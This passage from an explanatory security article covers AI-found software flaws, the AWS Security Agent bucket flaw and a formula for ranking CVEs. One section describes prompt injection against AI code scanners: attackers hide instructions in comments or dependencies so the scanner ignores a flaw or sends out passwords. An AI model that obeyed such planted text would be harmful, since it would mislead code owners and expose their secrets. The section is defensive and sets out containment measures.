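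People who find flaws can also protect users before they publish their findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to fix two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The security firm Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz independently found both. OpenAI worked with Wiz, Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before the announcement on 21 October. The two flaws appear to be the PHP2Shell flaws, which somebody had already tried to exploit by then.

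Few of these results concern agents. The CVE records Anthropic lists are mostly for general software such as LibreOffice, Wireshark and wolfSSL. A small MCP server may not qualify for a programme aimed at critical projects, but its maintainer can search for flaws inexpensively with an open workflow such as IronCurtain.

### An AI scanner is also an agent

A scanner that uses a language model may read code written by strangers. Czarniak warns that an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or a dependency, for example to ignore a flaw or send out passwords. The scanner often has access to private source code, which also makes it a valuable target.

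Its ordinary code can be flawed too. AWS Security Agent, a service that reviews code and tests software for weaknesses, connects to developers' tools through a plugin and an MCP server. Both had the bucket-ownership flaw mentioned earlier. AWS explains that the name of the bucket for scanned code came from the customer's account number, which is public information. An attacker could have worked out the name and registered it first. When the customer scanned a project, its source code and any credentials stored with it could have gone to the attacker's bucket.

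No model had to follow a malicious instruction for this to work. AWS fixed the plugin in version 1.1.0 and the MCP server in version 0.2.0, but updating does not recover a bucket name that someone else has already registered. AWS advises customers to check that they own the bucket, or to create it before their first scan.

AWS continuously reviews its critical code with AI tools, and its *Building AI defenses at scale* reports that Mythos Preview still found more ways to improve it. AWS doesn't say whether it had scanned the plugin this way. Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen reported the flaw.

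The limits on the invoice agent also suit a scanner. It can work on a copy of the code that contains no passwords, in a container that can contact only the model's provider. Czarniak also recommends testing a scanner's resistance to attack before letting it run code by itself.

### What catalogues are still for

Owners can use catalogues to decide which published flaws to fix first, which is more useful now that there are so many flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October. The November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports roughly 95,000 new CVE records for the year so far, of which only around 200 had entered CISA's KEV catalogue. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, even though the number of CVE records was far higher.

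Mandiant's guide offers a sample formula for ranking recorded flaws, with each part on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

Severity is the CVSS score multiplied by ten. The asset value depends on how exposed the system is and what data it holds. The threat value is 100 if relevant attackers are already using the flaw, and 25 if an attack is only theoretical and very complex. Here are two invented flaws:

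| | Flaw in an internal test server | Flaw in a public customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Severity value | 98 | 65 |
| Asset value | 25 | 100 |
| Threat value | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 39.6 | 93 |

A company that sorted by CVSS alone would fix the test server first. The weights are examples that a company can change. The asset value doesn't depend on a CVE record, so an owner can also use it to decide which agents should get narrow keys and containers before anybody finds a flaw in them.

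Once a flaw is public, a record helps many owners act at the same time. In November, attackers exploited a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to servers remotely. The flaw got a CVE number, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Software makers are also speeding up their releases. OpenSSH's developers plan to release more often because they have several times seen another researcher independently find a flaw that AI had already identified. Oracle has gone from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

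Shared names also matter more when the same flaw is discovered repeatedly. Calif and Wiz independently found one of the PHP flaws, and Anthropic's models found many flaws more than once. If each flaw has one number, a maintainer can merge the reports, and an owner can tell that two warnings require only one update. Anthropic's findings have received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories so far, and some maintainers released a fix without either.

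Owners can still use a late record to work out where to look for intruders. Suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual machines, for more than two months before Broadcom released a fix. Catalogue matching could not have warned anyone during that time. Afterwards, owners could use the record to identify which systems to update and which logs to search, going back to at least early September.
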